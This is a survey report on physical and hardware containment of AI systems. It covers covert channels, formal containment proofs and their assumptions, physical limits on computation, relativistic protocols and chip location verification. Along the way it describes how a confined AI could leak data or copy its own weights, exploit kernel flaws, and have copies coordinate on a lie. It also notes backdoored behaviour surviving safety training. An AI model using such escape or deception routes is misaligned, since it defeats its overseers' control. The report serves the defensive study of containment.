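# Physical and Hardware-Level Containment of AI Systems: Limits and Guarantees

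## What it means to contain an AI system

Containing an AI system means limiting the effects it can have outside the machine it runs on, however the system behaves. Containment relies on the machine and its surroundings, whereas most work on AI safety tries to give a system good aims or to detect bad ones. Computer scientists have studied how to run an untrusted program without letting it pass information to outsiders since the early 1970s, and AI researchers adopted much of that work when they began to think about programs that might outwit their operators.

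Physically, an AI model is a file of *weights*, the numbers set by training on a large body of data. For the largest models, this file takes up terabytes. It does nothing while it sits on a disk. To produce an answer, a computer loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, combines them arithmetically with the user's text and generates new text a fragment at a time. When the model works as an *agent*, other software reads that text and carries out the actions it names, such as opening a file or sending a message. Every step is a physical process, so the model can affect the world outside the machine only through a *channel*, which is any physical means by which the state of one system can affect the state of another.

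### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic statement of the problem. A customer runs a service, a program that somebody else owns, on confidential data. The service needs the data to do its job, and the problem is how the customer can be sure that it does not also pass the data to its owner. Lampson wanted any program, once confined, to be unable to leak data, and accepted that many programs would stop working as a result.

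The service can leak data in obvious ways, such as storing it until its owner next calls the service, writing it to a file that the owner can read, or sending it in a message to the owner's program. A less obvious way is through the bill that the owner must receive, because the amount can encode data. A strict format for bills only reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The service can also use file locks if the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service opens a file to signal "one" and leaves it closed to signal "zero", while the owner's program tries to write to the same file and notes whether the system refuses. With two more files as clocks, the service can send a stream of bits this way, even though it only reads files. It can also send data by alternating between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, which another program can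 detect from changes in the system's speed.

Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds. *Storage channels* are places that the confined program can write and an outsider can read, such as the file lock. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the program is supposed to have, such as the bill. *Covert channels* are effects that nobody built for communication, such as the load on the system. Many covert channels work by timing. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, explains that these send information by when something happens rather than what happens. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives an example closer to hardware: an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse code. If a physical effect gives information away by accident, as when a chip's power draw depends on the secret key it is using, engineers call it a *side channel*. The same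 effect becomes a covert channel once a program uses it on purpose to send information.

A program is guaranteed to be confined if it keeps no memory between runs and never calls another program. This rule is impractical because even reading a disk involves the supervisor, the core of the operating system. Lampson therefore let a confined program call others that were either confined too or trusted, which makes the supervisor responsible for preventing leaks. He handled the legitimate and covert channels by *masking*, in which the customer fixes in advance what each channel will show, as a purchase order fixes a price. The supervisor enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program or adding spurious disk accesses. Where that is too inefficient, the customer can accept a limit on how fast the channel leaks. The same options exist for physical channels, since an engineer can remove a radio,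 hold a chip's power draw constant, or accept a slow leak at a known rate.

### Bits and capacity

The size of even a small information leak can be measured in bits. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A message of *n* bits can identify one item among 2ⁿ, so twenty bits are enough to identify one item in about a million. The *capacity* of a channel is the highest rate, in bits per second or bits per use, at which it can carry information reliably.

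Noise lowers capacity but seldom abolishes it. Suppose each use of a channel sends a zero or a one, and noise flips it with probability *p*. The capacity in bits per use is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With no noise, C is 1, and with p = 0.5 the output is random and C is 0. At p = 0.49, the receiver gets each symbol right only 51% of the time, but C is about 0.00029. A program that uses such a channel a thousand times a second can, with suitable coding, send about 0.29 bits a second almost without error. This supports Lampson's remark that information will get through however small the effect on the system, as long as it is not zero.

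At that rate a 128-bit secret key leaves in seven and a half minutes. A terabyte of weights would take nearly 880,000 years.

### Acting, copying and switching off

Whether a leak matters depends on the container's purpose. Keeping an AI system from acting on the world is the most demanding purpose, because a single leaked bit may be enough if a machine outside treats it as the command to open a valve.

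Keeping the weights from being copied is easier in one respect, because the file is so large. But theft would still be serious, as the research organisation RAND (2024) explains in its study of weight security. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments), so a thief avoids nearly all of the expense and can remove every restriction on use. The model may also try to copy itself out, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) classes as a form of insider threat, although its first draft has no measures aimed specifically at this. The draft does require a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth around the weights, meant to hold even if other defences fail.

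Switching a system off requires a working channel from the operator to every machine it runs on. A system that is easy to switch off can still leak, and switching it off does nothing about copies or messages that have already left. Some authors nevertheless use "containment" for this kind of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses it to mean arresting an incident already under way by acting on the infrastructure the AI system depends on. The system may survive, as long as it can no longer operate freely. In this report, containment means a limit already in place before anything goes wrong.

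### Where containment can act

Physical law sets the outermost limits, since no signal travels faster than light and a running computer needs energy. The building is the next layer, with its walls, guards, shielding and perhaps an *air gap*, the absence of any network connection to the outside. The chip can block unapproved code or keep its memory encrypted, and the operating system keeps programs apart. The software that carries out an agent's actions is nearest to the model and can block any action not on an approved list.

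Thiergart and colleagues' design combines several of these. They put a laboratory's whole development network behind an air gap. Within that network, they keep the weights in single-building enclaves where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run, and they house the machines in shielded racks. They also want AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker has taken over the host computer, and they note that makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

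A failure low in the stack can undo the protections above it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cites Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain privileges they should not have and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. An agent that exploited it could have bypassed the controls in the software above. But only the upper layers have access to what an action means, so the layers are poor substitutes for one another. A metal wall, for example, cannot distinguish a payment from a weather query if both go out on the same permitted cable.

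### The parts of a guarantee

A *guarantee* is a proved statement about a mathematical model of a system, together with the assumptions under which the statement holds for the real system. Moon and Varshney's work on PocketFlow, a small software framework for building agents, shows these parts clearly.

The argument begins with a *specification*, a precise statement of what must never happen. In this case, the agent may read only files inside one folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. A *proof* then shows that a mathematical description of the framework starts in a permitted state and that, from any permitted state, any action leads only to permitted effects. By induction, no sequence of actions can break the rules. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified each step of the proof. The *threat model* states what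 the adversary is assumed to know, control and be able to do. Moon and Varshney assume the worst within the interface and represent the AI as a procedure with no content that may return any action, so the argument doesn't depend on the AI's aims or abilities. The *trusted base* is every part that must work as assumed, which here includes the policy itself, the proof checker, the compiler and the code that turns raw text into actions, but not the AI.

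A containment proof assumes that its description fits the machine. Moon and Varshney call their version of this assumption *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every effect the agent can have outside passes through the interface the proof covers. Their theorem cannot establish that this is true.

The specification can fail too. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal specifications. For an agent that retrieves documents, the standard template had no entry for the sensitive operation, and in one mode of working the language model left the nearest entry blank. The safety condition then constrained nothing, so it held trivially, and the specification passed all three quality checks and the proof checker.

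In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) argue that a proof is a deduction about a formal model, whereas the security of a real computer is an empirical claim. In the "row-hammer" attack, for example, rapid access to one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes cells change only when a program writes to them is still a valid deduction, but it doesn't show that a computer vulnerable to this attack is secure. Murray and van Oorschot also examined a proof that programs on a certain ARM processor design cannot leak information to each other. Its model included registers and memory but no clock, so the proof covered only attackers who cannot measure time.

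It is good practice to publish the assumptions behind a guarantee. *What the Proofs Assume* lists those behind the machine-checked proofs of seL4, an operating-system kernel. They include that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that it is running within its operating conditions. The document also states that the proof of secrecy covers only the channels in the model, which the project knows to be an incomplete set. Such a proof is still useful because it helps an evaluator decide where to look. Some researchers go further and hold that proof is the only way to control advanced AI.

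### RAND's security levels

RAND proposed a scale of threat models for the theft of model weights, and much of the later work has adopted it. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system can withstand.

| Level | What the system can do | Attackers at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals; capable groups making untargeted or low-priority attacks |
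| SL3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the top such institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

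Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of a thousand experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND drew the levels and the measures for each from the literature and from interviews with experts, who disagreed most about the top two levels. The words "likely", "plausibly" and "most" matter because meeting SL5 does not amount to a proof in the sense above.

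### A sealed computer with one wire

Take a computer in a closed metal case, with a model's weights already loaded and a single wire leading out to a screen. Its builder promises that nothing leaves except by the wire. Read literally, the promise is false at once: the computer turns electricity into heat, and the heat must get out or the chips fail. The promise has to concern information. Let X be everything that happens inside the machine, W the signal on the wire, and Z everything else that an observer outside can measure. The specification is then

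I(X; Z | W) = 0, for every program the machine could run,

where I(X; Z | W) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X to someone who already knows W. A practical version would replace zero with some small permitted rate. For the statement to hold of the actual box, all of the following must be true.

1. The power supply hides the computation. Chips draw more current when they are busy, so the supply line is a second wire unless a filter or an internal battery evens out the draw.
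2. The case stops electric, magnetic and radio signals at every frequency the circuits can produce, including at its seams and at the hole for the wire.
3. No sound, vibration or light that varies with the computation gets through.
4. The flow of heat does not vary with the computation in a way that anyone can read.
5. W includes everything about the wire: the timing of messages, the exact voltages, and any radio signal riding on the metal.
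6. The parts match their design. No supplier has added a transmitter, and no program can turn an ordinary circuit into an aerial stronger than the case can handle.
7. Nobody opens the case, attaches a cable or takes away a disk, whether during operation, at repair or at disposal.
8. Nothing left before the case closed, and no other copy of the weights exists outside.
9. Breakdowns carry no message. An operator who sees the machine stop learns something about its inside, and a program may be able to choose when to crash.
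10. The case and the filter go on working through heat, ageing and accidents.
11. The observer has no better instruments, and gets no closer, than the threat model allows.
12. No physical effect missing from this list carries information out.

The twelfth item is difficult because it requires effect exclusivity across every physical channel, not just a software interface. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex computer system, and offered six examples as a plausible enumeration. The other items need different kinds of evidence, from radio measurements to records of who holds the keys. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about a test environment should count as no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. The same rule fits here, since excellent shielding adds little if nobody has checked the locks.

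### How the idea entered AI safety

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed "leakproofing" an artificial intelligence by keeping it in a simulated world, but judged a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". In response, Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined an AI version of the confinement problem and proposed a protocol for safer confinement, in the modest hope of delaying harm while people still benefited from the system. The paper's strictest policy, as Babcock later summarised it in slides, is to ask a few multiple-choice questions, so the answers amount to a few bits and leave no room for hidden messages or tricks.

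Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy then took a more practical approach in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). Careful developers would want to test an AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) before using it, but the test might be dangerous, so they would need a container to run it in. Babcock's slides describe the container's job as enforcing a policy on what may come out, and grade containment by how much inconvenience developers will accept. At the lightest grade, developers use containment software only as long as it stays out of their way. The three followed the paper with *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017).

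Yampolskiy became more doubtful. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) concludes that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, and cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. If a harmful step were added to the end of a harmless program, a perfect harm detector would reveal whether the original program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve for all programs. The proof is sound, but it concerns prediction. Lampson's customer can confine a service without knowing what it will try to do, and a metal case also works without that knowledge.

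This independence from prediction separates containment from methods that work on the AI itself, such as safety training, monitoring a model's written reasoning and adversarial testing. Moon and Varshney argue that each of these methods depends on some property of learned behaviour that nobody can prove, and they cite models whose deliberately planted bad behaviour survived standard safety training. A container's assumptions concern ordinary code and hardware, and Moon and Varshney argue that these assumptions do not weaken as models improve. They are right that a model's capability does not affect whether the assumptions are true, but when one is false, a more capable system is more likely to find the unlisted channel or the ten-year-old kernel flaw. Containers of this kind also do not judge content. Even "oracle" designs, which confine an AI to answering questions, leave people open to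 social engineering, as *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* acknowledges, because a misleading answer goes through the permitted channel.

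## Limits set by energy and the speed of light

A more capable AI system may find a channel that its builders overlooked, but it cannot break a law of physics. Physical laws therefore set limits that hold for any system, and some of these limits have exact values. Most, however, are so far above what any machine does today that they provide no containment.

### What energy allows

The best-known bound puts a price on erasing information. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, sets out the argument, which goes back to the physicist Rolf Landauer. The microscopic laws of physics are one-to-one, so two different states of an isolated system never turn into the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, and the difference between the two cases has to go somewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it raises their entropy by at least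 k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature T this costs at least

E = kT ln 2

in heat. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the cost is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that erase information. John von Neumann had wrongly guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must use this much energy. Flipping a bit erases nothing, since the new value reveals the old one, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps like this. The bound therefore sets no minimum energy for computation in general, but it does apply to commercial chips, which erase information constantly.

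A second bound, which Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved, limits speed. A quantum system with average energy E needs at least a time πħ/2E to move from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. Here ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most

2E / πħ

operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. E is the energy that the machine holds, not the energy it uses up, so in principle a very fast computer could have a very small electricity bill. Nor does it help to divide the energy among many processors, because each then runs more slowly and the total stays the same.

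Memory has a ceiling too. By the Bekenstein bound, a sphere of radius R with energy E inside it can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light.

Lloyd applied these results to an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, in which all the mass is available as energy for computing. That energy, mc², is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. For a sphere of that size, the Bekenstein bound allows about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's own estimate of the memory is far lower, 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, because he based it on the entropy of hot radiation with the same energy and volume. A kilogram reaches the Bekenstein bound only as a black hole, which would hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. With its memory full, the laptop would be a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvin. Even if fewer than one in ten billion operations produced an error, correcting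 the errors would require a power throughput of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun.

For comparison, Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip introduced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts, has about 190 gigabytes of memory and performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

| | Nvidia B200 | Physical limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4 × 10⁻¹³ J per 16-bit operation | 3 × 10⁻²¹ J per erased bit | about 10⁸ |
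| Speed | 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | 5 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram | about 10³⁵ |
| Memory | 1.5 × 10¹² bits | 2 × 10³¹ for one kilogram in a litre | about 10¹⁹ |

The first two rows make the chip look slightly worse than it is, because multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about a thousand elementary logical steps. Counting those steps shrinks each gap by a factor of about a thousand, which changes nothing important.

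These bounds matter to containment because they prevent even a very powerful ordinary computer from finding a 256-bit secret key by trying every possibility. If it erased a single bit per attempt at 300 K, it would give off at least 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, while the Sun will emit roughly 10⁴⁴ joules in its whole life. Quantum search would cut the number of steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still enormous. The calculation covers only guessing, so it doesn't rule out an attack that uses a mathematical flaw in the cipher.

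Otherwise, the bounds allow an AI system to do nearly anything. Even a tight limit on computation would not limit the system's effects, since sending a bit through Lampson's file-lock channel takes almost no computation.

### A capped power supply

A limit on electrical power does bind today's machines. A program cannot change the transistors it runs on, so the energy that each operation costs has a floor which the hardware sets and the software cannot lower. Let e be that floor, P the greatest power the supply can deliver, and S the energy in batteries and capacitors inside the machine. In any period of length t, the machine can then perform at most

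(Pt + S) / e

operations, whatever program it runs.

With P at 10 kilowatts and the B200's figure for e, the limit is about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second once the stored energy is gone. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 140 years. Running a finished model takes much less computation, because each word fragment requires about two operations per active weight. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time could in theory produce 110,000 fragments per second on the same supply, although delays in fetching the weights from memory would keep the actual rate well below this. A cap of this size therefore rules out training a large new model but leaves ample power to run an existing one.

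An inspector can check the assumptions with ordinary tools. The machine must have no second power supply, and nobody may replace its chips with more efficient ones. The value of e must be the lowest that any program can reach, including programs that use lower-precision arithmetic, since 4-bit operations use less energy than 16-bit ones. Enforcing P with a software setting in the chip's driver adds the driver to the trusted base, whereas using a fuse or circuit breaker does not. Ordinary breakers tolerate a modest overload for some minutes, so they enforce P only as an average.

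The cap does not limit how much the system achieves per operation. Better algorithms get more from the same hardware, so a limit that seemed strict at installation may seem loose two years later. The cap also does not restrict computers elsewhere that do work for the system.

Cutting the power altogether gives a stronger guarantee. When the incoming power P is zero, the machine stops computing once its stored energy S runs out, and no program can prevent this.

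### Light speed as delay

Distance seems to offer a second kind of physical limit. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 299,792 kilometres per second in a vacuum and about two-thirds of that in glass fibre. Halfway round the Earth is 20,000 kilometres, so a signal takes at least 67 milliseconds in a vacuum and about 100 in fibre. A guarantee meant to hold against every conceivable signal has to be based on a delay of only 42 milliseconds, because relativity allows a signal to pass straight through the planet, a distance of 12,700 kilometres.

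A signal from a computer at the Moon's distance takes 1.3 seconds to reach Earth, so a harmful command from an AI system there would do its harm 1.3 seconds later than one sent from Earth. This delay helps little, because a warning cannot overtake the command, and people on Earth learn of it only when it arrives. Someone on the Moon who sees the transmission begin can cut it short but cannot recall what has already been sent.

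Distance slows any exchange of messages. An intruder on the Moon who needs a thousand exchanges with a computer on Earth, each depending on the last, would spend about 43 minutes on them. To delay every message by a day, the machine would have to be 26 billion kilometres from Earth, about where the Voyager 1 spacecraft is now after nearly fifty years of flight. But given a strong enough transmitter, distance doesn't limit the rate at which data can flow in one direction.

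### Questioning two machines at once

Signal delay does little to contain a machine, but it can strongly guarantee that one machine's answer does not depend on a question put to another. Two questioners a distance d apart each put a random question to a nearby machine at the same moment, and accept only an answer that arrives in less than the time d/c. Light takes d/c to travel between the questioners, so information about one question cannot arrive in time to affect the answer to the other.

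This holds regardless of the machines' capabilities or exact locations. The trusted base consists of the questioners' positions, their clocks, the secrecy of their questions until they send them, and the fact that nothing travels faster than light. For d/c seconds, distance blocks communication as an air gap is supposed to, without any shielding.

Computer scientists found a use for preventing communication before they used the speed of light to guarantee it. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson studied *zero-knowledge proofs*, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything that would help the verifier prove it. With one prover, such proofs for hard problems rest on an unproved assumption that certain mathematical functions are difficult to reverse. They showed that two provers who cannot talk to each other make the assumption unnecessary.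 In *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020), Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues compare this to police officers questioning suspects in separate rooms. Their experiment, which *Nature* published in 2021, instead placed the provers far enough apart that a signal travelling at the speed of light could not pass between them before they had to answer.

The provers claimed that they could colour a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. Each point had to get one of three colours, with no line joining two points of the same colour. Such a colouring can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check, and any problem whose solutions are easy to check can be restated as a colouring problem of this kind.

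The provers meet beforehand and number the colours 0, 1 and 2. They split each point's colour into two random labels that add up to it modulo 3. In each round, a verifier sends each prover one line of the graph and a bit that selects the first or second label. The prover returns that label for each end of the line.

Sometimes the verifiers send the same line with opposite bits. Adding the answers then gives the colours of the line's two ends, which must differ. Other times they send the same bit with lines that share a point, and the two answers must give the same label for that point. Provers who could communicate could easily cheat by hearing both questions first and inventing labels that add up to different colours. When they are separated, each must answer without knowing which test is under way. The verifiers learn nothing that would help them find a colouring, because a single label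 is a random number, and both labels together reveal only that the ends of one line differ. The provers shuffle the colours before every round, so the verifiers can't combine what they learn from different rounds.

Alikhani and colleagues used off-the-shelf equipment and a graph of 588 points and 1,097 lines. After half a million rounds, cheating provers had at most an e⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of passing. In the first run, the two pairs of verifier and prover were 390 metres apart, a distance light covers in 1.3 microseconds. The answers came back within 840 nanoseconds, and the whole proof took about two seconds. In the second run, the pairs stood on tables 60 metres apart, a distance light covers in 200 nanoseconds. The provers needed up to 192 nanoseconds to answer, and the proof took about one second.

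The bound of e⁻¹⁰⁰ applies to provers who share ordinary data. Provers could also share *entangled* particles, whose measurement results can match more closely than shared ordinary data allows, although nobody can use them to send a message. Alikhani and colleagues did not know whether their protocol would withstand this, but thought it likely. Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security*, call the protocol vulnerable. In their own protocol, one prover commits to a colour for every point and the other opens the commitments for a single random line. They proved that it holds against entangled provers, then ran it over 300 metres on a graph of the same size in 0.22 seconds. By their estimate, the earlier scheme for resisting entanglement would have needed about 10,000 years.

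### Commitments that distance enforces

The second protocol relies on *bit commitment*, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. One party, Alice, chooses a bit now and reveals it to Bob later. Bob must learn nothing about the bit before she reveals it, and Alice must be unable to change it after choosing. If each party stays in one place and they only exchange messages, no scheme can perfectly guarantee both conditions, even if the messages are quantum.

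*24-Hour Relativistic Bit Commitment* (Verbanis, Martin and colleagues, 2016) explains that bit commitment becomes possible when each party has two agents far apart. Alice's agents share a random string *a* in advance. Bob's first agent sends a random string *x* to Alice's first agent, who replies with *a* to commit to 0, or with *a* and *x* combined bit by bit to commit to 1. Either reply looks random to Bob. To open the commitment, Alice's second agent announces the bit and *a* to Bob's second agent. To cheat, Alice's second agent would have to announce a different string that fits the other bit, but computing it requires *x*, which has not yet reached that agent.

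The commitment holds only until light has had time to travel between the agents. In one single-round quantum version, it lasts at most half that time, which is at most 21 milliseconds for agents on Earth. For agents in Geneva and Singapore, the limit is 15 milliseconds, according to *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024). Verbanis and colleagues extended the commitment by having Alice's agents take turns, with each new reply committing to the string used in the previous one. With agents 7 kilometres apart in and around Geneva, they kept one bit committed for 24 hours. This took five billion rounds and 162 gigabytes of data, and Alice's chance of cheating successfully was less than one in a billion. The security proof for many rounds covers only classical attacks.

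The experiment set its clocks by GPS, whose signals an attacker can fake. Bob could instead rely on two good clocks that he synchronises beforehand. For agents 10,000 kilometres apart, a one-day commitment then tolerates a frequency error of about one part in a hundred million, and commercial clocks are well within that limit.

### What separation leaves open

An operator who questions two copies of an AI model at distant sites, looking for contradictions, may still miss a lie. The distance prevents coordination only during the test, so it has no effect on answers agreed beforehand. Two copies of one model are the extreme case of prior agreement, because with the same weights and the same input text they can tell the same lie without any contact.

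The colouring proof works even if the provers agree on their answers beforehand. If a graph has no valid colouring, no plan gives acceptable answers to every question, and random questioning soon finds a question where the plan fails. Most questions one would like to ask an AI system lack this structure. Two copies asked "will you try to copy yourself?" can both say no, and their answers will be consistent even if they are false.

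Slow computation is a further obstacle. Alikhani and colleagues' provers looked up numbers in a table, which took nanoseconds. A large language model needs about ten milliseconds to produce a single word fragment, in which time light travels 3,000 kilometres. To prevent two models from communicating while each reasons for ten seconds, their questioners would have to be three million kilometres apart, nearly eight times the distance to the Moon. The practical uses are therefore limited to those in which fast, simple hardware answers on a larger system's behalf.

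### Distance bounding

Timing can also show where a machine is. In *distance bounding*, a verifier sends a random number to a device and measures how long the reply takes. If the round trip lasts a time t, the device is no farther away than

ct / 2.

Distance bounding sends a device a number and times the reply. Because the signal cannot travel faster than light, a round trip of one millisecond means the device is at most 150 kilometres away, or about 100 if the signal goes through fibre. The number has to be random so that the device cannot reply before receiving it. A device can still delay its reply to seem farther away than it is, so distance bounding can prove that a device is near but never that it is far.

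Because no signal travels faster than light, response times can help catch some smuggled AI chips. The United States restricts which countries may receive the most powerful chips, but officials have little way of knowing where a chip goes after its sale. Tokyo and Shanghai are about 1,760 kilometres apart, so a signal from a server in Tokyo takes at least 11.7 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shanghai and return. An owner who claims to keep a chip in Tokyo can prove that it isn't in Shanghai by having it answer the server faster than that.

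*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains why satellite navigation is unsuitable for verifying a chip's location. GPS can be accurate to three metres, but the chip reports its own position, and equipment costing about $200 can feed it false signals. Real signals often fail to get through a data centre's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Delay-based checks combine distance limits from several "landmark" servers at known places to locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, which is often enough to tell one country from another. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million, including several years of upkeep.

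The strength of the guarantee depends on the signal speed that the verifier assumes. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a verifier might assume an effective speed of 100,000 kilometres per second and conclude from a 10-millisecond round trip that the chip is within 500 kilometres. A smuggler with a private fibre line, which avoids the detours and queues, could answer just as fast from 1,000 kilometres away. IAPS lists such lines, known as dark fibre, among the method's weaknesses. A verifier who assumes the speed of light in a vacuum cannot be fooled this way, but can only place the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Any tighter bound depends on assumptions about the network as well as physics.

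A deeper weakness is that timing locates whatever device replies, which may not be the chip. The chip identifies itself with a secret key in its circuits, and anyone who extracts the key can leave a cheap device near the landmark to reply while the chip works abroad. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider this a real danger when adversaries have physical access. They propose instead to recognise each GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual kind of AI chip) by small physical differences in its hardware, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. How well chips protect keys and enforce other rules depends on how they are built, which timing cannot measure.

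An air gap also conflicts with the use of outside landmarks, because a chip with no outside connection cannot reply to them. A facility that isolates its machines must either place a trusted landmark inside or open a channel for the replies.

### Can anyone prove a position?

Proving that a device is at a particular point is harder than proving that it is near a server. Suppose two verifiers at opposite ends of a line must check that a prover is at a point P between them, with position as the only credential. They time their messages to reach P simultaneously and expect the prover to reply to both ends immediately.

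In 2009, Chandran, Goyal, Moriarty and Ostrovsky showed that no protocol with ordinary messages can do this against adversaries who work together. One adversary stands on each side of P. Each copies the message from the nearer verifier, sends the copy to the other adversary, waits for the other message and computes the answer an honest prover would have given. Both answers arrive on time because the signals travel the same line at the same speed whether or not anyone is at P.

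Quantum messages looked like a remedy, since nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) describes a simple scheme in which one verifier sends a *qubit*, the quantum version of a bit, and the other says how to measure it. An adversary who intercepts the qubit can keep it or forward it, but not both. The scheme is secure if the adversaries begin each round with no entanglement. They then pass a single round with a probability of at most about 0.89, and adding rounds makes the probability that they pass all of them as small as one likes.

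Buhrman and colleagues then proved that enough shared entanglement breaks every possible scheme. Normally, two people who each hold part of a quantum system need two rounds of messages to carry out an arbitrary joint operation on it. If they share entangled particles, they can use quantum teleportation, which transfers a state using those particles and a few ordinary bits. By teleporting states back and forth many times without waiting for each other's results, they can carry out the operation with only one simultaneous exchange of messages, which is all the timing allows, and with as small a chance of failure as they choose.

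The theorem matters less in practice than its generality suggests, because the general attack requires an amount of entanglement that grows exponentially with the size of the protocol. Whether a scheme can be secure against attackers with less entanglement is the central question in the field, according to *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026).

*Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (Behera and Goyal, 2026) describes a protocol that increases the entanglement an attack requires. The verifiers give the prover a qubit, and one of them asks for it back at a random moment. The honest prover only has to wait, while the adversaries must use up entanglement at every moment when the request might come. If time were continuous, there would be infinitely many such moments, and any finite supply of entanglement would run out. Buhrman and colleagues' theorem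 assumes finitely many, so the two results are compatible. Behera and Goyal concede that no real machine can use continuous time, because of the Margolus–Levitin bound. With finitely many moments, the entanglement the attackers need still grows in proportion to the number of moments, while the resources the honest parties need barely change, so better clocks improve security. The proof assumes that the adversaries exchange only ordinary, non-quantum messages with each other during the test.

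Small-scale experiments have begun. In *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed two verifiers 195 metres apart and located a prover within a volume 4.5 times smaller than a classical protocol with the same delays could guarantee. Their method does not require trusting the quantum hardware, but as performed it protects only against adversaries with almost no entanglement at the start of each trial.

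Neither impossibility result applies directly to chip checks, because a chip has its key as a credential in addition to its position. Adversaries around an empty point P cannot give the chip's answer if none of them has the key. The check therefore depends entirely on keeping the key inside the chip, and refining the timing cannot make up for a leaked key.

### Location checks in products and law

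Chip location checks are now in commercial use. Nvidia introduced a monitoring system called Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses the servers' own status reports and communication delays to judge whether chips are at their authorised sites. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the system compulsory for newer cloud companies outside the United States. It also plans physical inspections after delivery, but has not said what happens to a customer who refuses. The status reports are less trustworthy than the delays, because a dishonest owner may be able to alter a report but cannot make a signal arrive sooner.

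Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compared ten methods for checking on exported chips, all of which could be ready within about a year. They rated delay-based checks as highly effective and not invasive, though new to export enforcement. They rated on-site inspection equally effective, but it is costly and intrusive, and sellers can deceive inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro set up non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of machines already on their way to China. Delay-based checks don't work on chips in crates or warehouses, because those chips can't respond. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using delay-based checks for continuous monitoring and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

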